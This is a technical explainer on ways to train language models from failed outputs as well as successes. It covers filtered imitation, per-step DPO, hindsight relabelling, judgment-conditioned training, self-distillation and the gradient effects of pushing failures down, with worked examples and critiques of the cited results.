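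Training on failures as well as successes matters when the same choice can lead to either. Qin and Springenberg use the example of a machine with two levers, where the left pays out half the time and the right always does. Suppose the initial policy picks each equally often. In 100 attempts, it wins about 25 times with the left lever and 50 times with the right. A policy trained to match those 75 successes pulls the left lever a third of the time and wins 83% of the time, although always pulling the right lever would win every time.

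Suppose a policy pulls two levers equally often and records 75 successes, 25 from the left lever and 50 from the right. The successes would be the same if it had pulled the left lever only 25 times and won every time. Successes show how often a choice led to a win, but failures are needed to count how often it did not. With fresh samples, the policy's own probabilities supply this missing count, so filtered imitation needs no failures to get a single training step right on average. Repeated rounds of sampling and training also eventually move the policy to the better lever. If each round fits the latest successes perfectly, the left lever's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9.

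The equivalent of the left lever in a language model is a sloppy method that often gives the right answer anyway.

### Getting more from stored successes

Training on successes alone can recover some of this loss. Qin and Springenberg multiply each success by a weight $q(y)/\pi_0(y)$, where $q$ is a delayed copy of the policy being trained, so successes that the policy has come to favour count more. The bound tightens as $q$ approaches the current policy, but the weights become noisier, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them. Their method scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 (20 of 30 competition problems) and outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

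*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing way to weight examples, found a smaller gain from this method. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on filtered data, the method averaged 31.86 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.28 for ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test on supervised data, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some benchmarks with Llama models.

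The competing scheme also has a weakness, because it weights each example by the probability that the model gives it. Examples the model already favours gain weight, and training concentrates on fewer and fewer of them. When Zhu and colleagues tested the scheme on 10,000 medical examples, average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. With an added penalty for moving away from the starting model, the scheme raised accuracy to 42.0%. These were supervised examples, not the model's own successes, but the result shows how much can depend on the weighting even when no failures are involved.

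*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a simpler weight. It treats supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, and replaces the zero with the model's current probability of success, $p$. Because the data contain no failures, this baseline changes the average update. It multiplies each prompt's examples by $1-p$, which shifts the training towards hard prompts. In the earlier batch of half easy and half hard prompts, the 3,686 easy successes and the 410 hard ones would each have a total weight of about 369, which would remove the bias between the two groups.

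### Wrong steps inside accepted solutions

So far, each output has been a single unit with one label. But a written solution has many steps, and a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept some solutions with bad steps. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The problem asks how much more she needs. One accepted solution calculates 100 × 2 = 200 for no reason, then goes back to 100 / 2 = 50 and reaches the right answer of $5. Filtered imitation trains the model on the irrelevant multiplication along with the rest of the solution.

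Setlur and colleagues measured how much harm such steps do and whether failures could help remove them. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions modelled on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The team fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on these to get a supervised baseline at each dataset size. They then compared three ways of adding the fine-tuned model's own outputs.

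The first method was filtered imitation. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the smaller model and kept at most four that were correct and varied. Training on these gave about the same accuracy as ordinary supervised training on twice as many synthetic problems. Having several solutions per problem was not the only reason, because training on even one self-generated solution per problem beat training on the larger models' solutions by more than a percentage point. The smaller model's own solutions were already more probable under the base model, and were therefore easier to learn from without memorising them.

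When the team held the problems fixed and increased the number of accepted solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They suspected that bad steps in the accepted solutions were the cause. To test this, they inserted steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer. Every altered solution still ended correctly, so the checker would have accepted it. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the supervised model that had generated the inserted steps.

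The second method, ordinary DPO on whole solutions, did no better than supervised training, even after the team tuned its main setting. Contrasting whole solutions can reward the bad steps in a success and penalise the good steps in a failure. In the egg problem, output D correctly calculates 7 × 12 = 84 before it gets the subtraction wrong. If output A words that first step identically, the step cancels out of the comparison, but if the wording differs, DPO lowers the probability of a correct step.

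The third method first locates the mistake, which a label on the whole output does not do. For each prefix of a solution, the model writes several new endings, and the share that succeed estimates the value of reaching that point. A step's advantage is the change in that value. Suppose the model solves the egg problem 25% of the time from the start, 60% of the time after "7 × 12 = 84", and never after "84 − 50 = 44". In output D, the first step then has an advantage of +0.35 and the second, where the mistake is, has an advantage of −0.60.

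In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a version of this idea that needs less computation. For each problem, they took eight wrong solutions and estimated the value of each step as the chance that at least one of five new endings would succeed. They then cut each wrong solution off at the first step with the lowest value and used DPO to contrast the shortened version with a correct solution. This per-step DPO matched supervised training on about eight times as many synthetic problems. It also improved accuracy by more than 6% when they applied it to the model trained on deliberately inserted bad steps. On MATH, also looking for bad steps in correct solutions reduced errors further.

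The eightfold figure counts synthetic problems, not the extra samples. If each wrong solution has five steps, scoring eight solutions with five endings per step takes 200 partial outputs per problem, on top of the samples needed to find eight failures. The twofold figure for filtered imitation also leaves out sampling, which took 100 samples per problem. Using more samples to reduce the number of problems needed makes sense if new problems from a large model are expensive and samples from a small one are cheap. Neither figure is a good measure of efficiency per sampled output or per unit of compute.

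The eightfold gain in data efficiency also sounds like a larger improvement in accuracy than it is. The team found that the error of supervised training fell in proportion to about $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. On those curves, eight times the data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and only 10% on MATH, so a method that reduces errors by those amounts counts as eight times more data-efficient.

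The method can also fail if the estimates are wrong. If the model has learned to recover from a bad step on its training problems, the new endings will succeed, so the step will look useful and training will reinforce it. Setlur and colleagues showed a related failure on a small path-finding task where models tend to memorise the crucial first move during supervised training. Per-step DPO sharply reduced test error when it began early in supervised training, but starting it after the model had memorised the data did no better than further supervised training, because the memorised move already had a high estimated value.

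### What later work found about whole-output labels

Later results support the idea that a failure is much less useful without information about where it went wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++, which trains only on successes, came within one percentage point of GRPO on average for both models they tested. They suggest that labelling failures by the final answer alone may be too coarse. On their Qwen model, several rounds of whole-solution DPO on fresh samples raised the average from 23.6% to 48.8%, while plain RAFT, which imitates successes, reached 52.3%.

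Decugis and colleagues studied what models learn when training averages many failures together. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems and varied the weight given to failures. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the internal representations of correct solutions were much more alike than those of failures. When training added up many unrelated failures, their individual effects largely cancelled out, leaving mainly one shared direction, which the researchers describe as suppressing tokens that are not code.

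That is a useful lesson early on, and giving failures more weight did speed up learning at first. Later the reward declined and ordinary GRPO caught up. This is consistent with the baseline identity, which shows only that the average failure gradient for a given prompt contains no new direction. The identity does not cover noisy batches, repeated steps on old data, or methods that weight prompts differently. The experiment involved only code and two models, and failures in other tasks may have more in common.

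### Near misses

A failure can also be informative because it is almost right. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on correct answers and another on wrong answers, both with the ordinary likelihood loss. To answer a test question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second, and picked the option with the highest score. They call the combination Likra, short for likelihood ratio. This let them vary the number of correct and wrong examples separately, which DPO's pairs do not allow.

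On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding a second copy of the model, trained on equally many wrong answers, raised it to 81%. Most of the improvement came suddenly, as going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a correct one, though only during a critical phase of training, which they place between 64 and 256 examples.

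Similar jumps appeared with two other models and on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the right continuation of a text. The method worked almost as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers, so it hardly needed positive examples.

Wrong examples helped most when they were near misses, meaning incorrect options from the same question. In an ARC question about which substance is a compound, for example, the right answer is table salt and one near miss is salt water. Answers to other science questions helped less, and unrelated text from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", helped least.

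Training on correct answers made those answers more probable but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones, which may explain this result. In the earlier example with 99 good answers, each answer had its own logit, so every success lowered the failure's logit. A neural network, however, shares parameters between similar texts, so training on "table salt" can also raise the logit of "salt water". The copy trained on wrong answers separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones much more clearly, although it never saw a correct answer during fine-tuning.

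The unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, above the 66% from correct answers alone, even though a phrase about a piano can't teach anything about compounds. Part of the gain may therefore come from subtracting a second model's score, which would remove some of the advantage of phrases that are probable after almost any question. Wrong options may also have a recognisable style that has nothing to do with the facts. Hamdan and Yuret favour another explanation, that the base model already knows most of the answers and a few hundred wrong examples bring this knowledge out.

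It is unclear how much of this carries over to models that write their own answers. Likra trains a separate model to imitate failures and uses it to reject options, which makes it closer to a checker than to methods that use failures to train a policy. Hamdan and Yuret note that it can't easily generate text and suggest using it to evaluate answers or detect false claims. The wrong answers were also short and came from the benchmark. A policy learning from its own failures has to produce the near misses itself, and a single step may be what makes a long solution wrong.

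## How can a failure be turned into an example to imitate?

A failure is a bad example to imitate because the output does not fit the instruction. A developer can fix this by changing the instruction to match the output, which is called relabelling, or by correcting the output, which is called repair. Most versions of both methods need more information from the checker than whether the output passed or failed.

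### Relabelling in robotics

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced relabelling in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). They trained a robot arm to push, slide, or pick up and place an object, with a reward that depended only on whether the object reached a given position. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), which used the method, writes such a reward as

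$$r(s,g)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if state } s \text{ satisfies goal } g\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong place, every step of the attempt gets a reward of −1, which gives the policy almost no guidance. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt again with a different goal, such as the place where the puck ended up, and recomputes the rewards, so the copy counts as a success for the new goal. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists four ways to choose that goal: the final state of the attempt, a random later state, any state from the same attempt, or any state seen so far in training.

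Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve the three tasks, but the arm learned them with relabelling. The pick-and-place policy also worked on a physical robot without further training.

Robot positions suit relabelling unusually well because the puck moves the same way whatever the goal was, so the copied attempt accurately shows how to reach the new goal. A program can also read the new goal from the puck's position. A language model's output does not come with a ready-made instruction that it fulfils.

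### Relabelling a wrong answer

Some wrong answers, such as output C in the egg problem, become correct if only the question is changed. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) automates this change for arithmetic problems that name a target value. Suppose the task is to make 34 from the numbers 7, 12 and 50, and the model writes 7 + 12 + 50 = 69. The method changes the target in the prompt to 69 and adds the new prompt and the model's answer to the training data as a success.

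Output B is harder to use, because it contains the false statement 7 × 12 = 74. No sensible question makes that working correct. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, avoided the problem by relabelling the quality of the answer instead of its content. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), would treat output B as follows:

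1. **Sampling.** The model receives the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and the egg question. It produces output B, which ends in 24.
2. **Relabelling.** The answer key rejects 24, so a script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The question and the output stay the same.
3. **Training.** Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of output B given the new instruction. Successes such as output A keep the original instruction.

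The cycle then repeats with new samples. HIR also cuts outputs at random points and trains the model to continue from there, with an instruction that fits the remaining part. HIR needs no information beyond the pass/fail label.

The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

Write $q_i$ for a question, $p_i$ for its instruction after relabelling, and $o_i$ for the output. The supervised term is the usual $-\sum_i\log\pi(o_i\mid q_i,p_i)$. The entropy term is the negative entropy of the model's output distribution, $\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k$, so minimising it keeps the samples varied. The contrastive term compares the probability of the same output under different prompts in the batch:

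$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{\pi(o_i\mid q_i,p_i)}{\sum_k\pi(o_i\mid q_k,p_k)}$$

Suppose the batch contains the egg question with both instructions, and output B has a probability of 0.3 under the instruction to give a wrong answer and 0.2 under the normal instruction to give a correct one. The fraction is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Training can increase it by raising the 0.3 or lowering the 0.2. Lowering the 0.2 makes the failure less likely under the normal instruction, so HIR combines imitation with an update that pushes down the failure's probability. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.001.

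### What the HIR experiments showed

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language model tests, using FLAN-T5-large, a small Google model from 2022. They compared HIR with filtered imitation and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning method that GRPO is based on. For reference, they also fine-tuned the model on the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the 12 task scores.

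| Task | Before training | HIR | Filtered imitation | PPO | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 15.6 | 61.2 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 6.6 | 42.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 90.3 | 66.7 | 11.0 | 90.0 |
| Date understanding | 35.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
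| Average of all 12 | 26.8 | 67.7 | 56.2 | 34.7 | 64.1 |

HIR beat filtered imitation by about 11 points on average and PPO by about 33. The paper's introduction gives similar figures but lists them in the reverse order. The PPO comparison is weak evidence, because those runs updated only two of the model's layers and the researchers tuned the settings on a single task.

The lead over filtered imitation is also uneven. The two shuffled-object tasks in the table account for 57% of it, and the average gain on the other ten tasks is about 6 points. On five objects, training on the correct answers gave 17%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The model had evidently failed to learn the task from good examples, so HIR's success there may be due as much to easier optimisation as to information in the failures. On seven objects, HIR scored 68.3% with a smaller FLAN-T5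 model and 42.6% with the larger one. Results this erratic should be checked with repeated runs, but the paper gives only one figure per task.

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, show how much HIR depended on regularisation. Without the entropy term, accuracy on geometric shapes fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, well below filtered imitation. On logical deduction with three objects, where the full method beat filtered imitation by 5 points, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 48.3% without the entropy term and to 23.3% without label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over other tokens.

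None of these ablations removes only the failures. The filtered imitation baseline comes close. According to the paper's appendix, it uses the same code and settings but drops the wrong answers. If both methods used the same regularisers, the regularisers alone cannot explain the gap. But dropping the failures also shrinks the dataset and leaves the contrastive term with no "wrong answer" instructions to compare. No reported run removes the contrastive term alone, so the benefit could come from making failures less likely under the normal instruction rather than from imitating them under the new one.

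### Why learning to give wrong answers can help

If training fits the labelled data perfectly, imitating failures under a separate instruction has no effect on the normal one. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that produced the samples and $\ell$ the label in the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the fitted model is

$$\pi(y\mid x,\ell)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\Pr(\ell\mid x,y)}{\Pr(\ell\mid x)}$$

When the label is "correct", this is the same distribution that filtered imitation learns, with the pass rate as the denominator. The failures affect only what the model does when asked for a wrong answer.

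Any benefit to the normal instruction must therefore come through parameters that both instructions share. A small training step of size $\eta$ on output B with the "wrong" instruction changes the log-probability of an output $y$ under the "correct" instruction by approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{correct})\cdot\nabla\log\pi(\text{B}\mid x,\text{wrong})$$

In a lookup table with separate entries for every prompt, this product is zero. In a neural network it can be positive or negative. The model may develop internal features that separate right answers from wrong ones, which would help with both instructions. But the two prompts differ by a single word, so the model may also learn to answer 24 to both. If it ignored the label completely, it would imitate all its own samples, and the pass rate on the egg problem would stay at 0.25.

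Inoculation prompting relies on the same separation. It adds a request for bad behaviour to bad examples, so that the model does not behave that way without the request.

### Relabelling with a real task

A new instruction that describes what the output achieved is more useful, because a user might give it. *AgentHER* (2026) applies this to failed runs by language model agents. GPT-4o mini reads a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a plausible user request that the run fully satisfies. A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks every claim in the request against the full record and rejects anything the record does not clearly support. Without this check, the rewriting model could describe a task that the agent only half completed, and the new example would also be a failure.

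In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one example, the robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. Their method, LfH, gives the video to a vision-language model with 235 billion parameters, which writes the instruction that the robot did carry out. The model can answer "Nothing" if the robot touched no object.

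In LfH, the vision-language model scores all eight attempts in the group against the new instruction, and the policy then trains with GRPO on both the original group and the relabelled one. An attempt that also fails the new instruction can still get a negative advantage, so LfH does more than imitate the relabelled attempt.

On simulated tasks, LfH matched GRPO's final performance in about 6 training steps instead of about 30, using roughly a fifth as many robot attempts. LfH kept 70–80% of the groups of attempts for training, while GRPO kept 20–40%. On a physical robot, LfH raised success on a new task from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. These counts exclude calls to the vision-language model, though a 30-billion-parameter version of that model preserved most of the gain.

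In control experiments, paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring the attempts without changing the instruction, and assigning random rewards each gave little benefit. When the new instructions were shuffled between groups but the attempts and rewards stayed the same, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%. The new instructions therefore had to match the behaviour in the attempts.

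The same team adapted HIR to one set of robot tasks, using a contrastive loss to imitate each relabelled attempt. After 20 steps, the adapted version had a success rate of 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. This shows that turning failures into valid examples doesn't guarantee useful training, but it isn't a fair test of HIR on text, because a rival team adapted the method to a different field.

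Relabelled data is also off-policy, because the robot chose its actions while following the original instruction. An exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all steps so far. The median product in these experiments was $1.9\times10^{-12}$, which is too small to use. LfH uses only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, but this introduces some bias.

### Grades and written judgments

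Labels can also indicate how good an output is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that with a reward model, HIR could use instructions such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". Quark, a method from 2022, sorts outputs into bands by reward, labels each with its band, trains the model on all of them, and uses the top band's label to generate new outputs. Conditional training is the general name for learning from text labelled by quality.

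If the model fitted the labelled outputs perfectly, the worse ones would again make no difference, because the distribution it learned for the label "top tenth" would be the same as the one learned by filtered imitation on only the top tenth. As with filtering, ranking outputs across all prompts favours easy questions, so the label would partly indicate the question's difficulty instead of the output's quality.

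A written judgment carries more information than a grade because it can identify the mistake. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of learning from such judgments, using 1,317 existing examples that each contained an instruction, a response and a judgment of the response's strengths and weaknesses. One method, a version of HIR, puts the judgment in the prompt and trains the model to produce the response that received it. Another trains the model to write the response and then the judgment. Two more have the model revise the response using the judgment, then either train it to imitate the revision or use DPO to train it to prefer the revision to the original.

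They tested these methods on a base model and on a chat model that had already been post-trained. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | LLaMA2-13b (base) | LLaMA2-chat-13b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 81.1 |
| Response conditioned on judgment | 10.2 | 36.7 |
| Response followed by judgment | 7.1 | 33.2 |
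| Imitation of revised response | 4.0 | 79.3 |
| DPO on revised and original responses | 3.1 | 83.2 |
| CUT | 61.1 | 90.7 |

Conditioning on judgments raised the base model's score slightly but more than halved the chat model's. Xu, Cai and colleagues argue that using bad responses as targets inevitably makes bad responses more likely. This is not inevitable, since a model could in principle learn to give bad responses only when conditioned on negative judgments, but the result suggests that the chat model did not learn this. Its score may also have fallen because the training responses came from an existing dataset and were worse than its own. Training on responses followed by judgments lowered the score similarly, which supports this explanation. On a summarisation task, however, conditioning on judgments improved both models.

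The paper's own method, CUT (contrastive unlikelihood training), uses the judgment to find the bad tokens. It calculates each token's probability twice, once with the real criticism in the prompt and once with false praise. In output B, a criticism of the multiplication should make "74" more probable than praise would. With only the plain instruction in the prompt, CUT then lowers the probability of tokens with a large difference and imitates the rest. It also trains on the whole failure with the criticism in the prompt, so it combines judgment-conditioned imitation with a push-down update. The large gain over judgment-conditioned imitation alone came from this combination, which needs a written criticism for every failure.

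### Repairing an answer with feedback

Repairing a failed answer avoids teaching the model to produce bad answers on request. For output B, a critic might point out that 7 × 12 is 84. The model then writes a new answer ending in 34, and the developer pairs it with the original egg question, leaving out the mistake and the criticism. If the checker accepts the new answer, the pair can be used like any other example in filtered imitation.

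The repaired answer is off-policy, like STaR's hinted answers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats the policy after feedback as a teacher for the policy without it. The method trains the first-attempt policy on sampled second attempts, with an objective that can include probability ratios to correct for the different prompt. This is *self-distillation*, in which the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher has more information.

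Self-distillation does not have to generate a second answer. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the method, called SDPO, goes back over the original answer with feedback $f$ in the prompt and recalculates the probabilities of the next token at every position. It then minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

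while holding the teacher's probabilities, on the right, fixed. The update is equivalent to a policy gradient with a separate advantage for every possible token, equal to the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose that after "7 × 12 =", the student gives 74 a probability of 0.5 and 84 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher, having seen the criticism, gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The advantages are $\ln(0.05/0.5)\approx-2.3$ for 74 and $\ln(0.9/0.4)\approx+0.8$ for 84. The update lowers the wrong token and raises the right one, although the model never sampled an answer containing 84. GRPO would give every token in output B the same advantage.

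Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed test cases as feedback for competitive programming. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Recalculating probabilities takes some extra computation but no extra sampling. To keep training stable, they used a slowly changing teacher, made by averaging recent versions of the model or by mixing the current model with the starting one.

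SDPO can also work with only a pass/fail label if at least one answer to the prompt succeeds. It puts a successful answer in the teacher's prompt and has the teacher re-evaluate the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues report an average score of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO across five science and tool-use tasks and two models. One model on one task, Olmo3-7B on chemistry, accounts for about 70% of that lead, and SDPO did worse than GRPO in three of the ten comparisons.

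### What makes feedback useful

The form of the feedback also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) gave the teacher either a reference solution or a critique that followed the student's own reasoning step by step. Training with the critique scored 5.27 percentage points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution may take a different route from the student's, while the critique changed the probabilities mainly at the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. The critique thus gives credit per step, using a critic model instead of many sampled endings. The comparison with GRPO is also a comparison between a detailed critique and a single bit of information.

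An error message may not be enough, because it can show that a program failed without showing which decision caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation with raw feedback got worse when successes were rare. The paper proposes that the teacher first write an explanation tracing the failure to an earlier mistake, then use it to guide the student. This depends on the model's ability to diagnose its own errors, because a wrong diagnosis would give every token in the answer a misleading target.

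### Learning from a stronger model's failures

A failed attempt can serve as the extra information. For *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 69,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1. During training, some prompts included one of these solutions and instructed the model to find the errors and solve the problem correctly. Other prompts contained only the problem. A checker scored all the new answers and GRPO updated the model as usual, so the model was never trained to imitate the failed solutions. The share of prompts with a failed solution fell gradually to zero.

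Attempts from both kinds of prompt share a GRPO group, which helps when eight direct attempts would all fail. If one attempt succeeds when the prompt includes the failed solution, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. Training on that success raises the probability of a good answer only for the longer prompt, so the benefit for the plain problem again depends partly on shared parameters.

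On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding ReflectRL to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 42.4%. Adding it to DAPO raised the average from 38.4% to 43.5%. Supervised training on a similar number of correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave 36.4%. With GRPO, ReflectRL also raised the average on three benchmarks outside mathematics from 20.9% to 40.0%, which Bi and colleagues interpret as evidence of general reasoning skills. Most of that increase came from ARC, which rose from 22.5% to 65.4%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model trained with GRPO alone was probably failing to answer in the right format, and part of the gain may have come from learning the format.

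The trained model's own failures helped only slightly, and failures from a weaker model made its answers worse. DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions were usually correct for a long stretch before the error, and the benefit depended on both that stretch and the error. ReflectRL therefore needs an answer key and failed attempts from a stronger model. Its results are weak evidence that a model can get the same benefit by reflecting on its own failed attempts.

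### Keeping mistakes as context

Repair can also mean training on only the good parts of an output. Suppose the model writes "7 × 12 = 74. No, 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 50 = 34." The checker accepts the answer, and filtered imitation would train the model to make the mistake as well as to correct it. *ROSS* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, keeps the whole text in the context but excludes "7 × 12 = 74" from the loss:

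$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens to imitate and 0 for the rest, and the sums run over all the selected trajectories. GLM-5's developers use the same kind of masking, but the ROSS experiments measure how much it helps.

The team applied ROSS to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after the model had finished reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. They kept the old trajectories from that training that had a correct final result, and had a separate model, GLM-5.2, mark the passages worth imitating. After on-policy distillation, the model averaged 58.4% on six benchmarks. Ordinary filtered imitation on the old successes lowered this to 57.7%. Training on every token of only the successes that GLM-5.2 accepted gave 58.5%, and excluding the bad passages from those successes gave 62.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair,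 ROSS raised the score from 64.2% to 68.4%, while filtered imitation raised it to 65.2%.

The excluded passages made up about a tenth of the tokens in successful mathematics answers and about a quarter in successful code. In mathematics they were mostly mistakes that the model later corrected, and in code they were mostly unnecessary exploration. Finding them required a capable reviewer to judge each passage, which provides far more information than a pass/fail label. ROSS also discards every trajectory whose final result is wrong, so the only useful corrections it recovers come from successful trajectories.

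## What happens when training pushes failures down?

A push-down update needs only a pass/fail label, not a new instruction or a repaired answer. But the label doesn't show what the model should write instead, and the probability taken from the failure must go to other outputs, which may also be wrong.

### The effect on the next token

At each position, a language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the log-probability of a sampled token $s$ gives

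$$\frac{\partial \log p_s}{\partial z_k}=\begin{cases}1-p_s & \text{if } k=s\\ -p_k & \text{if } k\neq s\end{cases}$$

An update of size $\eta$ that pushes the sampled token up therefore adds $\eta(1-p_s)$ to its logit and subtracts $\eta p_k$ from the logit of every other token $k$. An update that pushes the sampled token down subtracts $\eta(1-p_s)$ from its logit and adds $\eta p_k$ to the logit of every other token, so the other tokens that were already likely gain the most.

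Suppose that after "7 × 12 =", the model gives a probability of 0.2 to 84, 0.7 to the common mistake 74, and 0.1 to the rare mistake 94. The table shows the effect of steps with $\eta=1$, which are much larger than real training steps.

| Update | 84 (right) | 74 (wrong) | 94 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Push 84 up | 0.504 | 0.394 | 0.102 |
| Push 74 down | 0.280 | 0.594 | 0.127 |
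| Push 94 down | 0.144 | 0.832 | 0.024 |
| Push 94 down three times | 0.036 | 0.963 | 0.001 |

Pushing 84 up lowers both of the other logits, but the probability of 94 still rises slightly, because 74 loses so much that 94 has a larger share of what is left. Pushing 74 down also makes the right answer more likely, though by less than pushing 84 up, and some of the freed probability goes to the other mistake. When 94 is pushed down, most of the freed probability goes to 74, the model's most likely answer, and 84 becomes less likely. After three such steps, 94 has almost disappeared and the right answer has lost most of its probability.

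With fresh samples, these effects balance out. The model produces 74 seven times as often as 94, so updates on 74 dominate. Weighted by the frequency of each mistake, the two push-downs change the logits by an average of +0.16 for 84, −0.14 for 74 and −0.02 for 94. Pushing up 84 in the two draws in ten where it appears gives the same average change, as the baseline identity requires. The balance holds only while the failures in the training data appear as often as the current model would produce them.

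YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, classify tokens by how pushing them down affects entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They call a sampled token a peak if its probability is above $C=\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0.54 in the example, and a valley if it is below. Pushing down a peak such as 74 usually raises entropy (here from 0.80 to 0.93 nats), while pushing down a valley such as 94 lowers it (to 0.52).

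To test this, they trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and restricted the updates to one type of token at a time. When training pushed down only peaks, the model's text became increasingly random and its reward collapsed. When training pushed down only valleys, reward often improved at first, but the model eventually became confident and repetitive, and then collapsed too.

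*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a group contains many failures, pushing them down scatters the freed probability across the vocabulary and raises entropy. This happens when training pushes down 74, but not when it pushes down 94. Training on failures can make a model more random or more repetitive, depending on how likely the failures' tokens were.

### Why the push may not stop

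In the earlier two-output example, steps on stored successes shrank during training, while steps on stored failures grew. The loss on a success, $-\log p$, can't fall below zero, but the log-probability of a failure falls towards minus infinity as its probability approaches zero. The gradient on the failure's logit meanwhile grows towards its maximum of 1.

With on-policy sampling, the push against a failure weakens as the failure becomes rare. A failure with probability $p$ makes up a share $p$ of the draws, so the average push on its logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on failures alone in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, and they count it among the method's strengths that updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Training on a stored dataset lacks this safeguard,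 because the failure appears in the data just as often when its probability is one in a million as when it was one in ten.

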